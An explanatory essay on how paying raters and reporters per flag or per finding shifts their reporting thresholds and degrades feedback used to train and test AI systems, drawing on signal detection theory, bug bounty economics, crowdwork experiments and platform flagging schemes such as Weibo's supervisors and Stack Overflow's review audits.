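# How paying people per flag or per finding distorts human feedback on AI systems

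## Why pay per flag changes what people report

Human feedback on AI systems is people's judgements of what those systems produce. Developers use it to train and test the systems and find their faults. They usually pay the people who give it, and how they pay affects the judgements.

Suppose a rater, whose job is to read and judge model answers, receives 1,000 answers from a chatbot and earns $1 for each one she flags as unsafe. A flag is a report that a particular item, such as an answer, a post or a passage, has a problem. Fifty of the answers are unsafe, some of them obviously, but many of the 1,000 are hard to judge. For example, a list of cleaning products that should never be mixed is a safety warning, but it also tells readers how to make a toxic gas. She earns a dollar only if she flags it. The payment can influence her even if she never lies, because she can settle her doubts in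 favor of flagging. If she flags everything without judging, she makes $1,000 and the company learns nothing about which answers are unsafe.

The rater and her employer are invented, and documented rater pay can be quite different. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a study of how people judge chatbot answers, paid raters £0.30 for each pair of answers they scored and £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors. A rater who found no errors earned as much as one who found ten. Both are per-item pay, meaning pay for each unit delivered, but the unit is a flag in the invented case and a completed task in the real one.

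### What developers do with the feedback

A preference label is a person's judgement of which of two model answers is better, or less harmful. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers to guide the AI system's training. A safety flag marks a single answer as harmful. Developers count flags to estimate how often a model misbehaves, and use them to train filters. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or behave badly to find its faults. Developers use the transcripts of successful attempts as test cases and training material. Some raters write critiques, which explain what is wrong with an answer and help developers correct it or train a model to spot similar mistakes.

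A red-team transcript often documents a finding, which is a reported fault in a system rather than a problem with one item. Software companies have long bought findings through bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for each valid security vulnerability reported. These companies have run into the problems of paying for reports on a large scale, and much of the theory below comes from people who studied bug bounties.

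### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the rater starts out on an hourly wage, and flags 100 of her 1,000 answers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (50 answers) | 40 hits | 10 misses |
| Harmless (950 answers) | 60 false alarms | 890 correct rejections |

Precision is the share of reported items that are real problems, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of real problems that get reported, here 40 out of 50, or 80%.

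A company that pays for flags usually sees only the left-hand column of this table. It can tell hits from false alarms only after triage, the work of checking incoming reports and deciding which are valid and how serious they are. Triage produces a confirmation rate, the share of submitted reports that the team accepts as valid, which is precision as the team judges it. Recall is much harder to observe, because a missed problem produces no report.

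Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, splits a person's performance on such a task into two parts. Sensitivity is the ability to tell real problems from false ones. The reporting threshold is how sure a person must be that a problem is real before reporting it. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, illustrate the split with a made-up eye clinic that diagnoses glaucoma from fluid pressure alone. If doctors call every reading of 20 or more a case, they catch 90% of the people who have the disease and wrongly alarm half of those who do not. If they wait for a reading of 35, they alarm very few healthy people but miss more than half of the sick. Raising the cutoff changes the threshold but not how well the pressure reading separates sick people from healthy ones.

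The same holds for the rater. Psychologists measure sensitivity as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a normal curve. Her hit rate of 80% and false-alarm rate of 6.3% give a d′ of about 2.4. Now move her to $1 per flag, and let her lower her threshold until she catches 90% of the unsafe answers. If her d′ stays the same, her false-alarm rate has to climb to about 13.8%. She flags 45 unsafe answers and 131 harmless ones. Five more real problems have come with 71 more false alarms, and her precision has dropped from 40% to 26%.

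Because unsafe answers are rare, flagging more leniently adds many false flags for each extra unsafe answer it catches. Swets and colleagues make the same point about cracks in aircraft wings. Missing a crack is terrible, but cracks are so uncommon that a lenient threshold produces an unworkable number of false positives.

Where should the threshold sit? Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the standard answer, which is to choose the threshold with the highest expected value:

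EV = α·[h·P(hit) + m·P(miss)] + (1 − α)·[a·P(false alarm) + j·P(correct rejection)]

Here α is the share of items that are real problems, and h, m, a and j are the payoffs of the four outcomes. Pay per flag attaches money only to the two outcomes in the "flagged" column, so a miss costs the rater nothing and a correct rejection earns her nothing, although the company cares about both. The company can attach money to those two outcomes as well by using golden questions, which are test items with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work to check the rater.

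People do respond to such payoffs, though by less than the equation's optimum. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed 319 people two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which had more. On some trials a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other, with no penalty for wrong answers. Participants leaned towards the side worth more points. Their median threshold moved 0.19 to 0.30 units from neutral on the theory's scale, but a shift of 0.67 to 0.74 would have earned the most points. Their sensitivity also fell slightly, so the textbook assumption that payoffs change the threshold but not ability is only approximately right. When the researchers instead told people that one side was three times as likely to be correct, thresholds moved much further, to between 0.55 and 0.75.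 Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that people put accuracy ahead of earning points. Judging dots for points is very different from flagging answers for a living, and it is an open question whether people would still put accuracy first for larger sums.

### The reporting threshold in money

For a single report the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Someone has come across what may be a fault, and thinks it is real with probability p. Writing it up costs her c, in time or money. She earns b if the checker accepts it and loses k if the checker rejects it; k might be a forfeited deposit or a dent in her reputation. This is conditional pay, pay only for items that a checker accepts. If the checker never errs, her expected gain from reporting is

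p·b − (1 − p)·k − c

and she comes out ahead when

p > (c + k) / (b + k)

The right-hand side is her reporting threshold. If the bounty b is $500, a report takes $50 worth of work (c), and rejection costs nothing, the threshold is 50/500, or 10%. If an AI system writes the report and c drops to $2, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and she breaks even with one accepted report in 250. A $50 charge for each rejection raises the threshold back to 52/550, or about 9.5%.

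Bounty platforms and companies already use both levers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists the rules they have adopted, mostly in response to a flood of AI-written reports that led one software project, curl, to end its bounty. The platform Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output. The lost deposit is a k that doesn't apply to honest mistakes. Since May 2026, GitHub has required a working demonstration of every reported bug, which raises c.

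A reporter's threshold can also be too high. Suppose a valid finding is worth $5,500 to the company and triage costs $100 per report. After paying the bounty, the company nets $5,000 on a valid report, so it gains from reading any report with more than a 2% chance of being real. A reporter with a 10% threshold withholds findings that the company would want to see, while one with a 0.4% threshold submits many that it would rather not read. On these numbers, a forfeit of about $8 would bring the reporter's threshold to 2%, and a $50 forfeit raises it too far.

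Under unconditional pay, which rewards every item submitted, the reporter gains b − c whether or not the fault is real. The probability p no longer affects her gain, so there is no threshold. Whenever b exceeds c, she gains by submitting anything, including things she knows to be false. Only honesty or fear of losing the work holds her back. The rater paid $1 per flag is in this position, and a planet-marking experiment that paid people for each mark they made came close to it.

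Real checkers make mistakes, which puts most schemes somewhere in between. Write T for the threshold under a perfect checker, and suppose the actual checker accepts real findings with probability r and false ones with probability f, where r is the larger. The reporter's threshold becomes

p > (T − f) / (r − f)

With AI-written reports and no forfeit, T is 0.4%. A checker who wrongly passes one false report in a hundred has an f of 1%, which exceeds T, so the threshold disappears and conditional pay works like unconditional pay. With the $50 forfeit, the same error rate has little effect. If the checker also accepts 90% of real findings, the threshold is still about 9.5%. Wrongful rejections raise the threshold. If T is 10% and the checker passes no false reports but rejects half of the real ones, a reporter needs to be 20% sure of a finding before it is worth writing up. Checking errors are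 probably a bigger problem for safety flags than for software bugs, because a tester can often run an exploit to see whether it works, whereas two careful people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models a hacker who divides time between looking for vulnerabilities and checking which discoveries are real. The hacker's income depends only on the number of valid discoveries submitted, whether or not they were checked. Checking therefore adds nothing to income, and the hacker earns most by doing none. Hackers do some checking in practice, but Laszka and colleagues cite figures showing that many reports were still invalid. Bugcrowd marked 34.5% of submissions to its public programmes invalid between January 2013 and June 2015, and HackerOne reported a share of 54%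 on its own platform. After HackerOne let companies require a good track record and limit how often a hacker could report, its share fell to around 25%. That is HackerOne's own before-and-after comparison, and Laszka and colleagues warn that such strict rules also reduce the number of valid reports.

### Five effects to look for

"Paying for flags makes them worse" runs together several things that can happen separately and that leave different traces.

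1. A lower reporting threshold. People report what they would once have let pass. Hits and false alarms both go up, precision falls, and sensitivity stays roughly where it was.
2. Less time per item. A minute spent on checking is a minute not spent on the next paid unit. Here sensitivity itself suffers, so false alarms can rise with no extra hits to show for them. Paying for accuracy can have the reverse effect. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people with a bonus for accurate labels spent 3.14 seconds on each image against 2.47 seconds without it, 27% longer, and their accuracy rose by 2 percentage points.
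3. A choice of easy or repeatable targets. A red-teamer who discovers one wording that draws out a harmful answer can submit it forty times with the nouns changed. Each report is valid and precision looks excellent, yet the company has bought a single finding forty times over.
4. Exaggerated severity. This arises where pay rises with seriousness. If the worst that can happen to an inflated claim is that the triage team marks it down to its true grade, claiming the top grade is worth trying at almost any odds.
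5. A change in who takes part. Average quality can shift although no individual behaves any differently, because a reward attracts some people and the rules around it put off others.

The remedies differ accordingly. A deposit forfeited on rejection raises the threshold for reporting, but it does not prevent forty valid copies of one finding, and it may make the last effect worse. Oyama and colleagues model a bounty programme in which researchers and attackers race to find the same severe bugs, and anti-spam rules burden only the researchers. When that burden is raised enough to shrink the pool of expert researchers from about 26 to 9, the company saves on triage, but attackers find more of the bugs first. Where triage is cheap, the company is worse off overall. The model omits the low-quality reports that the rules exist to deter, so it shows a cost of the rules without their main benefit.

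### Paying for what can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the general problem for economists in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach whatever the tests covered instead. Most jobs similarly combine work that is easy to measure with work that isn't, and both draw on the same limited attention.

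In their simplest model, a worker splits his attention between a task that can't be measured (t₁) and one that can (t₂). How tired he gets depends only on the total. The employer values both tasks, and the job is worth nothing if t₁ is zero. The worker is willing to put in a certain amount of effort without any incentive. Under a fixed wage he does that amount and, because he doesn't care how it is divided, follows the employer's instructions. With any positive bonus for t₂, he earns more for every minute he moves from the unmeasured task to the measured one. He therefore moves all of them, t₁ falls to zero, and the job becomes worthless to the employer. The employer does best to pay no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

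That result is stark because the assumptions are. In a more general version, where the worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task without treating them as interchangeable, the best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured effort, C₁₂ is how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes tiring by itself. The more the two tasks compete, the lower the rate should be. If they help each other along, C₁₂ is negative and the rate should go up.

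Pay per flag measures only part of a rater's work. It leaves out reading an answer to the end, clearing harmless answers correctly, looking for kinds of problems nobody has listed, and admitting doubt. Most of these take time that the rater could spend flagging. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, contractors usually get strong incentives because they own the asset that careless work would damage. Many raters are freelancers, but that reason doesn't apply to them because they don't own the dataset. Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that manufacturers who use piece rates often monitor quality closely, and their objection to piece rates weakens as the unmeasured part of the work becomes measurable.

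Twenty-five years later, in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional and are typically best avoided. His example was the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

### What goes unfound without a reward

The best argument for paying is that it gets people to look for faults. The threshold formula leaves this out because it starts with a person who has already found a possible fault. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, hackers search until they expect another hour to earn them less in bounties than the hour is worth to them elsewhere. If the bounty is low enough, they never start. The model leaves out curiosity and reputation, which do motivate some people, but few will spend a week probing an unfamiliar system without pay. A programme that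 pays nothing may receive few false reports and still have very low recall.

Experiments support the claim that paying people can make them try harder to find things. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), online workers proofread a text, and some were offered a bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. Those offered the bonus found an average of 1.2 more typos than workers offered no bonus, a difference that was barely statistically significant. A target of 100% produced no significant gain. Workers earned nothing extra for each additional mark, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of paying per flag.

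Bug bounties do pay per finding, and the evidence there is more direct. In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its bounty programme, by up to 200% for the vulnerabilities with the greatest impact. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Google researchers, found that the company then received more high-value bugs, and that the supply of these bugs responded strongly to the size of the reward. The study is a before-and-after comparison at one company, and the higher rewards went to findings that Google had already judged valuable, which is much narrower than paying per flag.

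## An experiment that paid people for each mark they made

The rater in the opening example earned a dollar for every flag, right or wrong. The experiment closest to her situation comes from *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013). Mao, Kamar and colleagues hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for planets around distant stars. They randomly assigned each worker to be paid per mark, per chart or per minute.

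The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search data from the Kepler space telescope. Kepler measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. When a planet crosses in front of its star, it blocks a little of the light, and the star's light curve, a graph of its brightness over time, dips for some hours. A planet like Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1%, and one like Earth by only 0.01%. Stars also vary in brightness on their own, and telescope data contain errors, so even a careful worker can easily miss a planet or mark a dip that has another cause. Workers drew a box around each dip they thought a planet had caused, which is much like flagging it.

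The researchers needed known answers to score the marks, so they used 250 real light curves to which the Planet Hunters team had added the dips of simulated planets, up to six per curve. They mixed these with 750 curves with no known planets, so that workers wouldn't expect one every time. A mark was correct if its centre fell inside a simulated dip. On the easiest curves, the dip was five times as deep as the typical noise, and on the hardest it was no deeper than the noise.

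None of the pay depended on accuracy. A banner at the top of the screen showed workers how they were earning money and how much they had made so far. Three controls blocked the most obvious ways to earn money without doing the work. Workers could make at most 8 marks on a curve, had to spend at least 5 seconds on each curve, and lost their session after 3 minutes of inactivity.

### The pilot

The researchers based their first pay rates on how the volunteers had behaved. They offered 4.53 cents per mark, 5.57 cents per curve or 8 cents per minute. At any of these rates, someone who worked as fast as the volunteers and marked as many dips would have earned $4.80 an hour.

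The paid workers went faster than the volunteers. Those paid per mark made 1.96 marks per curve and earned about $11 an hour, while those paid per minute made 1.45 marks per curve and earned $4.80 an hour. A few of the workers paid per mark earned over $30 an hour. Workers began comparing their earnings on discussion forums and wondering why the task paid some of them so well.

Because the wages were so far apart, the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in the work came from how workers were paid or how much. For the main experiment, they cut the rates to 1.97 cents per mark and 3.31 cents per curve, recruited new workers and asked them not to discuss the task.

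### More marks, but no more planets

In the main experiment, 356 workers examined over 17,000 curves.

| Pay | Hourly wage | Seconds per curve | Marks per curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.897 | 0.635 | 0.485 |
| Per curve | $5.58 | 21 | 1.384 | 0.660 | 0.454 |
| Per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.348 | 0.713 | 0.497 |
| Volunteers | none | not comparable | 1.250 | 0.656 | 0.518 |

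At the same hourly wage, workers paid per mark made 41% more marks per curve than workers paid per minute, but found a slightly smaller share of the planets. So nearly all of the extra marks must have been false or repeats of a dip the worker had already marked.

Workers paid per mark spent 19% less time on each curve. They probably marked more doubtful dips, which alone should have raised recall, but also looked less carefully, so the two effects on recall roughly cancelled out.

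The published precision figures probably understate the damage from paying per mark. Only a quarter of the curves had simulated planets, with at most six dips each, so the average was at most 1.5 dips per curve. Workers paid per minute found about half of these, or at most 0.75 per curve, and made 1.35 marks per curve, so their precision was at most about 55%. The published figure is 71%, so it almost certainly leaves out the curves without simulated planets. By the same arithmetic, precision over all the curves was about 31% lower under pay per mark than under pay per minute, whereas the published figures differ by only 11%.

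For the curves that had planets, dividing recall by precision gives the number of marks made for each real dip. This was 0.76 under pay per mark and 0.70 under pay per minute, a difference of only about 10%. The difference over all curves was 41%, so most of the extra marks must have been on curves with nothing to find. This assumes that the published figures are simple averages over all marks. If it is right, it is a problem for anyone paying for safety flags, because most of what a chatbot writes is harmless and has nothing to flag.

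Pay per mark was cheaper, though. Examining a curve cost about 3.7 cents, compared with 4.6 cents under pay per minute, and recall was nearly the same. But someone has to check the additional marks, of which there were 0.55 per curve. Checking them cancels the saving if it costs more than about 1.6 cents per mark, which is less than the researchers paid for each mark.

The size of the payment seems to have mattered little. The payment per mark fell by 57% between the pilot and the main experiment, but marks per curve fell only from 1.96 to 1.90. The two experiments used different workers at different times, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

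### Faint planets

On the hardest curves, workers paid per mark and volunteers found the largest share of the planets, and workers paid per curve found by far the smallest. Workers paid per minute did best on easy curves. A person who marks only clear dips will miss faint planets, so a reason to mark doubtful dips helps find them. A company that badly wants to catch subtle problems, and can check reports cheaply, might accept the false alarms. But pay per mark had the lowest precision at every level of difficulty, and on the hardest curves the volunteers' marks were significantly more precise.

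Mao and colleagues suggested that workers paid per mark might subconsciously "see" more planets without being openly dishonest. The workers' earnings are consistent with that idea, or at least rule out wholesale cheating. Someone who put 8 marks on each of 200 curves, the most the researchers allowed in a session, would have earned $31.52, while the average session under pay per mark earned about $1.47. But the experiment can't separate a change in what people saw from a decision to mark dips they doubted, because a box on a curve doesn't show how sure the worker was.

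Fear of rejection may also have restrained the workers. On Mechanical Turk, an employer can reject a worker's submission, which costs the worker the pay and lowers an approval rating that other employers use to screen applicants. In the exit survey, many workers wrote that they had stopped because they weren't sure their work was good enough. Some were afraid of rejection, and others didn't want to hand in bad data. The pay was officially unconditional, but it may not have felt that way to the workers. They might have made more false marks if they had been certain of being paid for each one.

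Mao and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other tasks, because they studied one unusual task on one platform, with workers who had seen only a short tutorial. The comparison with volunteers is even weaker, because the volunteers used a different interface, sometimes answered extra questions, and included dedicated amateur astronomers.

### Bonuses for finding what others found

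*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* tested a proofreading bonus that depended on how well people worked. To earn it, they had to find 75% of the typos that others found. In the largest of these experiments, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers looked for 20 typos that the researchers had planted in an article, for a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn the $1 bonus, and others got an extra $1 however well they did.

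Workers with the conditional bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than workers with no bonus, and so did workers who were given the extra dollar unconditionally. The conditional bonus cost less, at an average of $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50.

The researchers think the guaranteed dollar bonus made people work harder because workers didn't believe it was guaranteed. Workers thought the employer might reject poor work, so they took more care when more money was at stake. To test this explanation, the researchers told some workers that they would be paid as long as they found a single typo, and put one in the first few lines. Among workers with no bonus, this promise reduced the number of typos found by 1.5, which was about as much as the bonus had increased it.

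The size of the bonus and the target for earning it both mattered. A 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. A target of 25% of the typos that others found did about as well as a target of 75%, although the 25% target's improvement over no bonus was not statistically significant. Workers with a target of 5 typos found 1.9 fewer than those with the 25% target, even though 25% of 20 typos is also 5. Workers didn't know how many typos there were, so those with the percentage target may have kept looking because they couldn't tell when they had found enough.

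Bonuses also failed on some tasks. The researchers call a task effort-responsive if people do it better when they put in more effort, and they used time spent as a rough measure of effort. Each additional minute spent proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found. When workers transcribed short recordings of heavily accented speech, those who took longer were no more accurate, and bonuses didn't help, even though workers without a bonus got only about 75% of the words right. The researchers recommend that employers first run a small trial at a flat rate and check whether slower workers do better. By this test, a bonus would probably help when people read a long answer for a buried error, but not when they flag an obvious threat.

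The researchers counted the true typos that each worker found, but did not report how many correct words workers wrongly marked as misspelt. A worker could in principle have earned the bonus by listing every unfamiliar word. In another of their experiments, workers looked at 20 pairs of pictures, 10 of them identical, and decided which pairs differed. They could earn $1 by getting 80% right. Calling every pair different would have scored only 50%, which would not have earned the bonus. Workers offered this bonus did better than every other group, including one that received the same dollar unconditionally. A bonus for flagging can therefore improve accuracy if it also counts the harmless items people correctly leave alone.

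### Changing the unit of pay

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the planet experiment, but several other experiments have varied what people are paid for. Mason and Watts did so in 2009, before the planet experiment. In one of their tasks, described in the Pennsylvania Gazette, people put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. Higher pay led them to sort more pictures, but no more accurately. Mao and colleagues summarise a second comparison, in which Mason and Watts paid some workers for each task and others only after they completed a bundle of tasks. The workers paid by the bundle put in more effort and completed more tasks. Ikeda and Bernstein, in *Pay It Backward*, likewise concluded from a twenty-day field experiment that paying for each small task reduces how much people do.

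Those schemes set quotas for completed tasks. A quota for flags could easily backfire, because a rater who is two flags short of her next payment has a strong reason to find two more.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) ran the closest later test of pay per mark, reported in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. Under the standard scheme, workers received 16 cents for a photograph with up to 7 faces and 44 cents for one with more. Other workers earned 4 cents for each face they boxed correctly, with only the first 4 cents guaranteed. This conditional pay per mark should have encouraged people to keep looking until they had found every face.

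Paying workers for each correct face lowered the quality of their work. Hettiachchi and colleagues scored the work by how closely the boxes matched the true outlines, with a zero for each missed face. Workers on the standard scheme scored 73.7 out of 100, while those paid per correct face scored 59.5, with the sharpest drop on crowded photographs. The researchers blame the low guaranteed payment. Workers saw an offer of a few cents and had to trust a stranger to pay the rest later, so many may have decided that the extra faces weren't worth the risk. In a third scheme, the researchers fixed the pay in advance at 4 cents for each face actually in the photograph, and workers scored 69.1. This removed the uncertainty but let workers pick out the crowded, better-paid photographs first.

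Workers did best with flat pay and golden questions that showed them their mistakes straight away. They scored 75.5, and further refinements, including warnings and bonuses, raised the score again. As with the typos, the score left out boxes drawn where there was no face, so it can't show whether pay per correct face produced more false marks or fewer.

Flagging can also mean extra work for the worker. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the participants only had to say whether a figure was right. The others also had to type in the correct figure whenever they called one wrong, for no additional pay. This second group flagged fewer figures, as the threshold formula would predict.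 They wrongly rejected fewer correct figures but missed more errors, and their overall accuracy was about the same as the first group's.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. It may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Some of the errors were also too hard to catch. Participants caught 82% of the errors with changed digits but only 31% of those that required understanding the accounting rules.

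In a more recent experiment, reported in *Closing the Motivation Gap*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,400 people four posts on a mock social network. Every post had a genuine photograph, but half had captions that put the photograph in a false context. Some participants earned money for running a reverse image search, which finds where else a picture has appeared online, and others for correctly judging whether the post was accurate. Neither payment favoured calling a post false.

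At first, only the people paid to search judged the posts significantly better than people offered nothing, by about 0.3 points on a scale from −4 to 4. A week later, with no money on offer, that advantage had gone, and people who had earlier been paid for correct answers did best. But some of them may have remembered the answers, because they had found out immediately whether each of their answers was right, and the later test reused all four original posts and added only two new ones.

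The first result is more useful to a company that pays for flags, because paying people to look something up can improve their judgement without giving them a reason to prefer either verdict.

### Pay per task and pay per hour

Employers usually pay annotators for each item they finish or for their time, rather than per flag, and the planet experiment also compared these two methods. Workers paid per minute spent over 60% longer on each curve than workers paid per curve, and had higher precision and recall. Paying per minute also cost about 40% more per curve. Some of that money went to idle time, as workers paid per minute were inactive 15% of the time, compared with 10% for workers paid per curve.

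*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) raises the usual objection to paying for time, which is that online workers who report their own hours have a reason to exaggerate them. It adds that a flat rate per task remains the norm partly because it is easier to budget for. An hourly wage also may not remove the pressure to hurry. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that the outside firms that employ annotators by the hour may still set quotas.

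The evidence from other kinds of work is more favourable to piece rates. Mao and colleagues cite a study of Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, which became 44% more productive after it switched from hourly wages to pay per windscreen. But Safelite also had a policy that discouraged shoddy work, and a badly fitted windscreen is easier to trace to its installer than a careless label is to its annotator. Al-Ubaydli and Andersen found that piece rates can raise both the quantity and the quality of work when workers don't know how closely their employer is watching, because workers take the piece rate as a sign that the employer is good at monitoring and so work more carefully. That effect presumably wears off if they learn that nobody checks.

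*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, recommends hourly rates based on how long the work really takes, because a flat rate per task penalises careful people. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) paid annotators by the hour to build a dataset of contradictions between scientific reviewers. The annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes for each pair of reviews and worked at most six hours a day.

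*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, offered contributors a choice between co-authorship and pay for each question and answer. The basic rate rose with the size of the contribution, from $0.50 to $0.70 per question. Beyond 2,000 questions, it dropped to $50 per additional 1,000, or 5 cents each, which left contributors little reason to pad a large submission.

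## Rewards for flagging posts on social platforms

In most of the experiments above, the researchers had inserted the planets, typos or errors themselves, so they could tell good flags from bad ones. Social platforms have rewarded flagging on a much larger scale, but they have no known answers to check flags against. Their own staff decide whether a flagged post breaks the rules, and outsiders see only the figures the platforms publish.

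### Weibo's paid supervisors

In September 2017 Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, advertised for 1,000 users to become "supervisors" and flag pornographic, illegal or harmful posts. China's internet regulator had just fined the company, and the regulator's Beijing office oversaw the scheme, according to Fortune's *China’s Weibo Will Reward Censors With Free Apple iPhones* (2017).

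The Diplomat (2017) reported that Weibo offered supervisors, who worked in their spare time, an allowance of 200 yuan (about $30) each and required at least 200 flags. One critic on Weibo calculated this as one yuan per flag, which is the average for a supervisor who made exactly 200. The best performers each month could also win iPhones or notebook computers. Weibo's notice didn't define "harmful". If the allowance depended on reaching 200 flags, a supervisor earned all of it with the 200th, and further flags only improved the chance of a prize.

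The prizes were for the largest number of valid flags, so this part of the scheme was conditional pay. Global Voices' *China's Sina Weibo Hires 1,000 Supervisors to Censor ‘Harmful Content'* (2017) omits the word "valid" from its English translation, but the Chinese notice printed alongside includes it. It is unclear whether rejected flags counted towards the 200 flags.

Weibo employees checked each flag and decided whether to delete the post, and its owner could appeal. One user who collected deletion notices concluded that one flag from a supervisor was enough to start a review, but that it took ten from ordinary users.

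Within about a week, users were complaining that supervisors flagged ordinary photographs of women in swimwear or showing their legs. Users started with a credit score of 80 and lost two points for each photograph deleted. If a user's score fell below 40, nobody could share their posts. The critic who had worked out the rate per flag blamed the payments and objected that supervisors faced no penalty for bad flags. Global Voices notes that users could file complaints against supervisors who abused their power. Nobody seems to have counted how many harmless photographs the supervisors flagged.

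The only outcome figures on record are Weibo's own. *Weibo Shutters Accounts in Wake of Crackdown* (Mo, 2018) reports that the supervisors had flagged more than 3 million possible pornography violations by late January 2018, and that Weibo called 99% of these flags "correct". If the team still had about 1,000 members, each of them flagged roughly 750 posts a month, nearly four times the quota, so the quota alone can't explain that many flags. The prizes may have helped, the supervisors may have been keen, or pornography may have been very easy to find.

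The 99% is the share of flags that Weibo's checkers confirmed, and they had good reason to agree with the supervisors. Leaving a banned post up could bring another fine, while deleting a harmless one did the company little harm. If the checkers confirmed most false flags, supervisors gained by flagging almost anything. The figure is therefore equally consistent with careless supervisors and lenient checkers, or with careful supervisors who flagged only obvious pornography. An independent reviewer could have distinguished between these explanations by judging a random sample of the flagged posts, but no such review seems to exist.

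The figure also doesn't measure recall. That same month, regulators made Weibo suspend its trending and search-ranking functions for spreading "obscene" content, so in their view a lot of it was still appearing on the platform.

### YouTube Heroes

YouTube already had a flagging programme when it began to offer points. In 2012 its staff noticed that some users were unusually accurate at flagging videos, and gave these "Trusted Flaggers" a tool for flagging many videos at once. YouTube (2016) put their accuracy at over 90%, three times that of the average flagger, which implies that about 30% of ordinary flags were right. But YouTube had picked them because they were accurate, so the gap doesn't show that the title or the tool made anyone better at flagging.

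In September 2016 YouTube introduced a programme called YouTube Heroes. Members earned one point for each accurate flag, one for each line of subtitles and ten for an answer voted best on the help forum, according to The Duquesne Duke's *YouTube Heroes proves villainous to users*. Members rose through levels as they earned points, and at Level 3 those who had "demonstrated their proficiency" could flag many videos at once. YouTube's staff still decided which flagged videos to remove.

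Only accurate flags earned points, but this was a limited safeguard because a flag takes seconds and YouTube's announcement mentions no penalty for a wrong one. Under the threshold formula, someone who wanted points would gain by flagging even doubtful videos, and mass flagging would reduce the effort per flag even further. However, YouTube at first admitted only people with good records, and anyone who wanted points could also earn them by writing subtitles.

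The video announcing YouTube Heroes collected over 810,000 dislikes and fewer than 24,000 likes. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad And The Misunderstood Of 'YouTube Heroes'* (2016) explains that video makers already dealt with abusive flags every day and feared that mass flagging would make the problem worse. They were reacting to the programme's rules, before it had time to produce results. YouTube doesn't seem to have published any figures on the accuracy of the Heroes' flags, so the only available evidence is the rules and the complaints.

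### Stack Overflow's review queues

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and volunteers do much of the moderation. New users wrote 11% of the content but attracted more than 44% of the flags. In response, the site created a review section in 2011 to make "janitorial work" more fun (Stack Overflow, 2011). It later added badges for completing 250 and 1,000 reviews in a queue.

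Reviewers earned badges for completing reviews, whatever their verdict. This encouraged them to finish quickly, and the quickest verdict is usually that nothing is wrong. Some reviewers clicked "approve" or "No Action Needed" on everything. Other users called this robo-reviewing, although real people were doing it. For about a month after the badges appeared, nobody tested the reviewers, and they approved and even upvoted spam. Users were still finding some of that spam in 2014.

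In *First Post / Late Answer Robo-Review Solutions*, apaul proposed that "No Action Needed" should stop counting towards the badges, arguing that reviewers should upvote good posts, act on bad ones and skip any they were unsure about. But many posts are just acceptable, and a reviewer who correctly left one alone would have earned no credit towards a badge. The change would have brought the badge closer to a reward for flagging, although upvotes would also have counted.

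Stack Overflow introduced golden questions, which it called audits, into its review queues. In most queues, an audit was either a very bad post that the site had already deleted or a good one with many upvotes. In the queue for suggested edits, it was an edit to which a program had added random words. An audit counted towards the badge only if the reviewer passed it, and repeated failures led to a suspension from reviewing. Users estimated that about one review in 20 was an audit, and in early 2013 reviewers passed almost 90% of them.

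An experienced user wrote in 2014 that reviewers who had approved everything reviewed well after their suspensions, and that only a handful kept approving everything. This is one observer's judgement. The site's staff could see the audit results, but they don't seem to have published a comparison of review quality before and after the suspensions.

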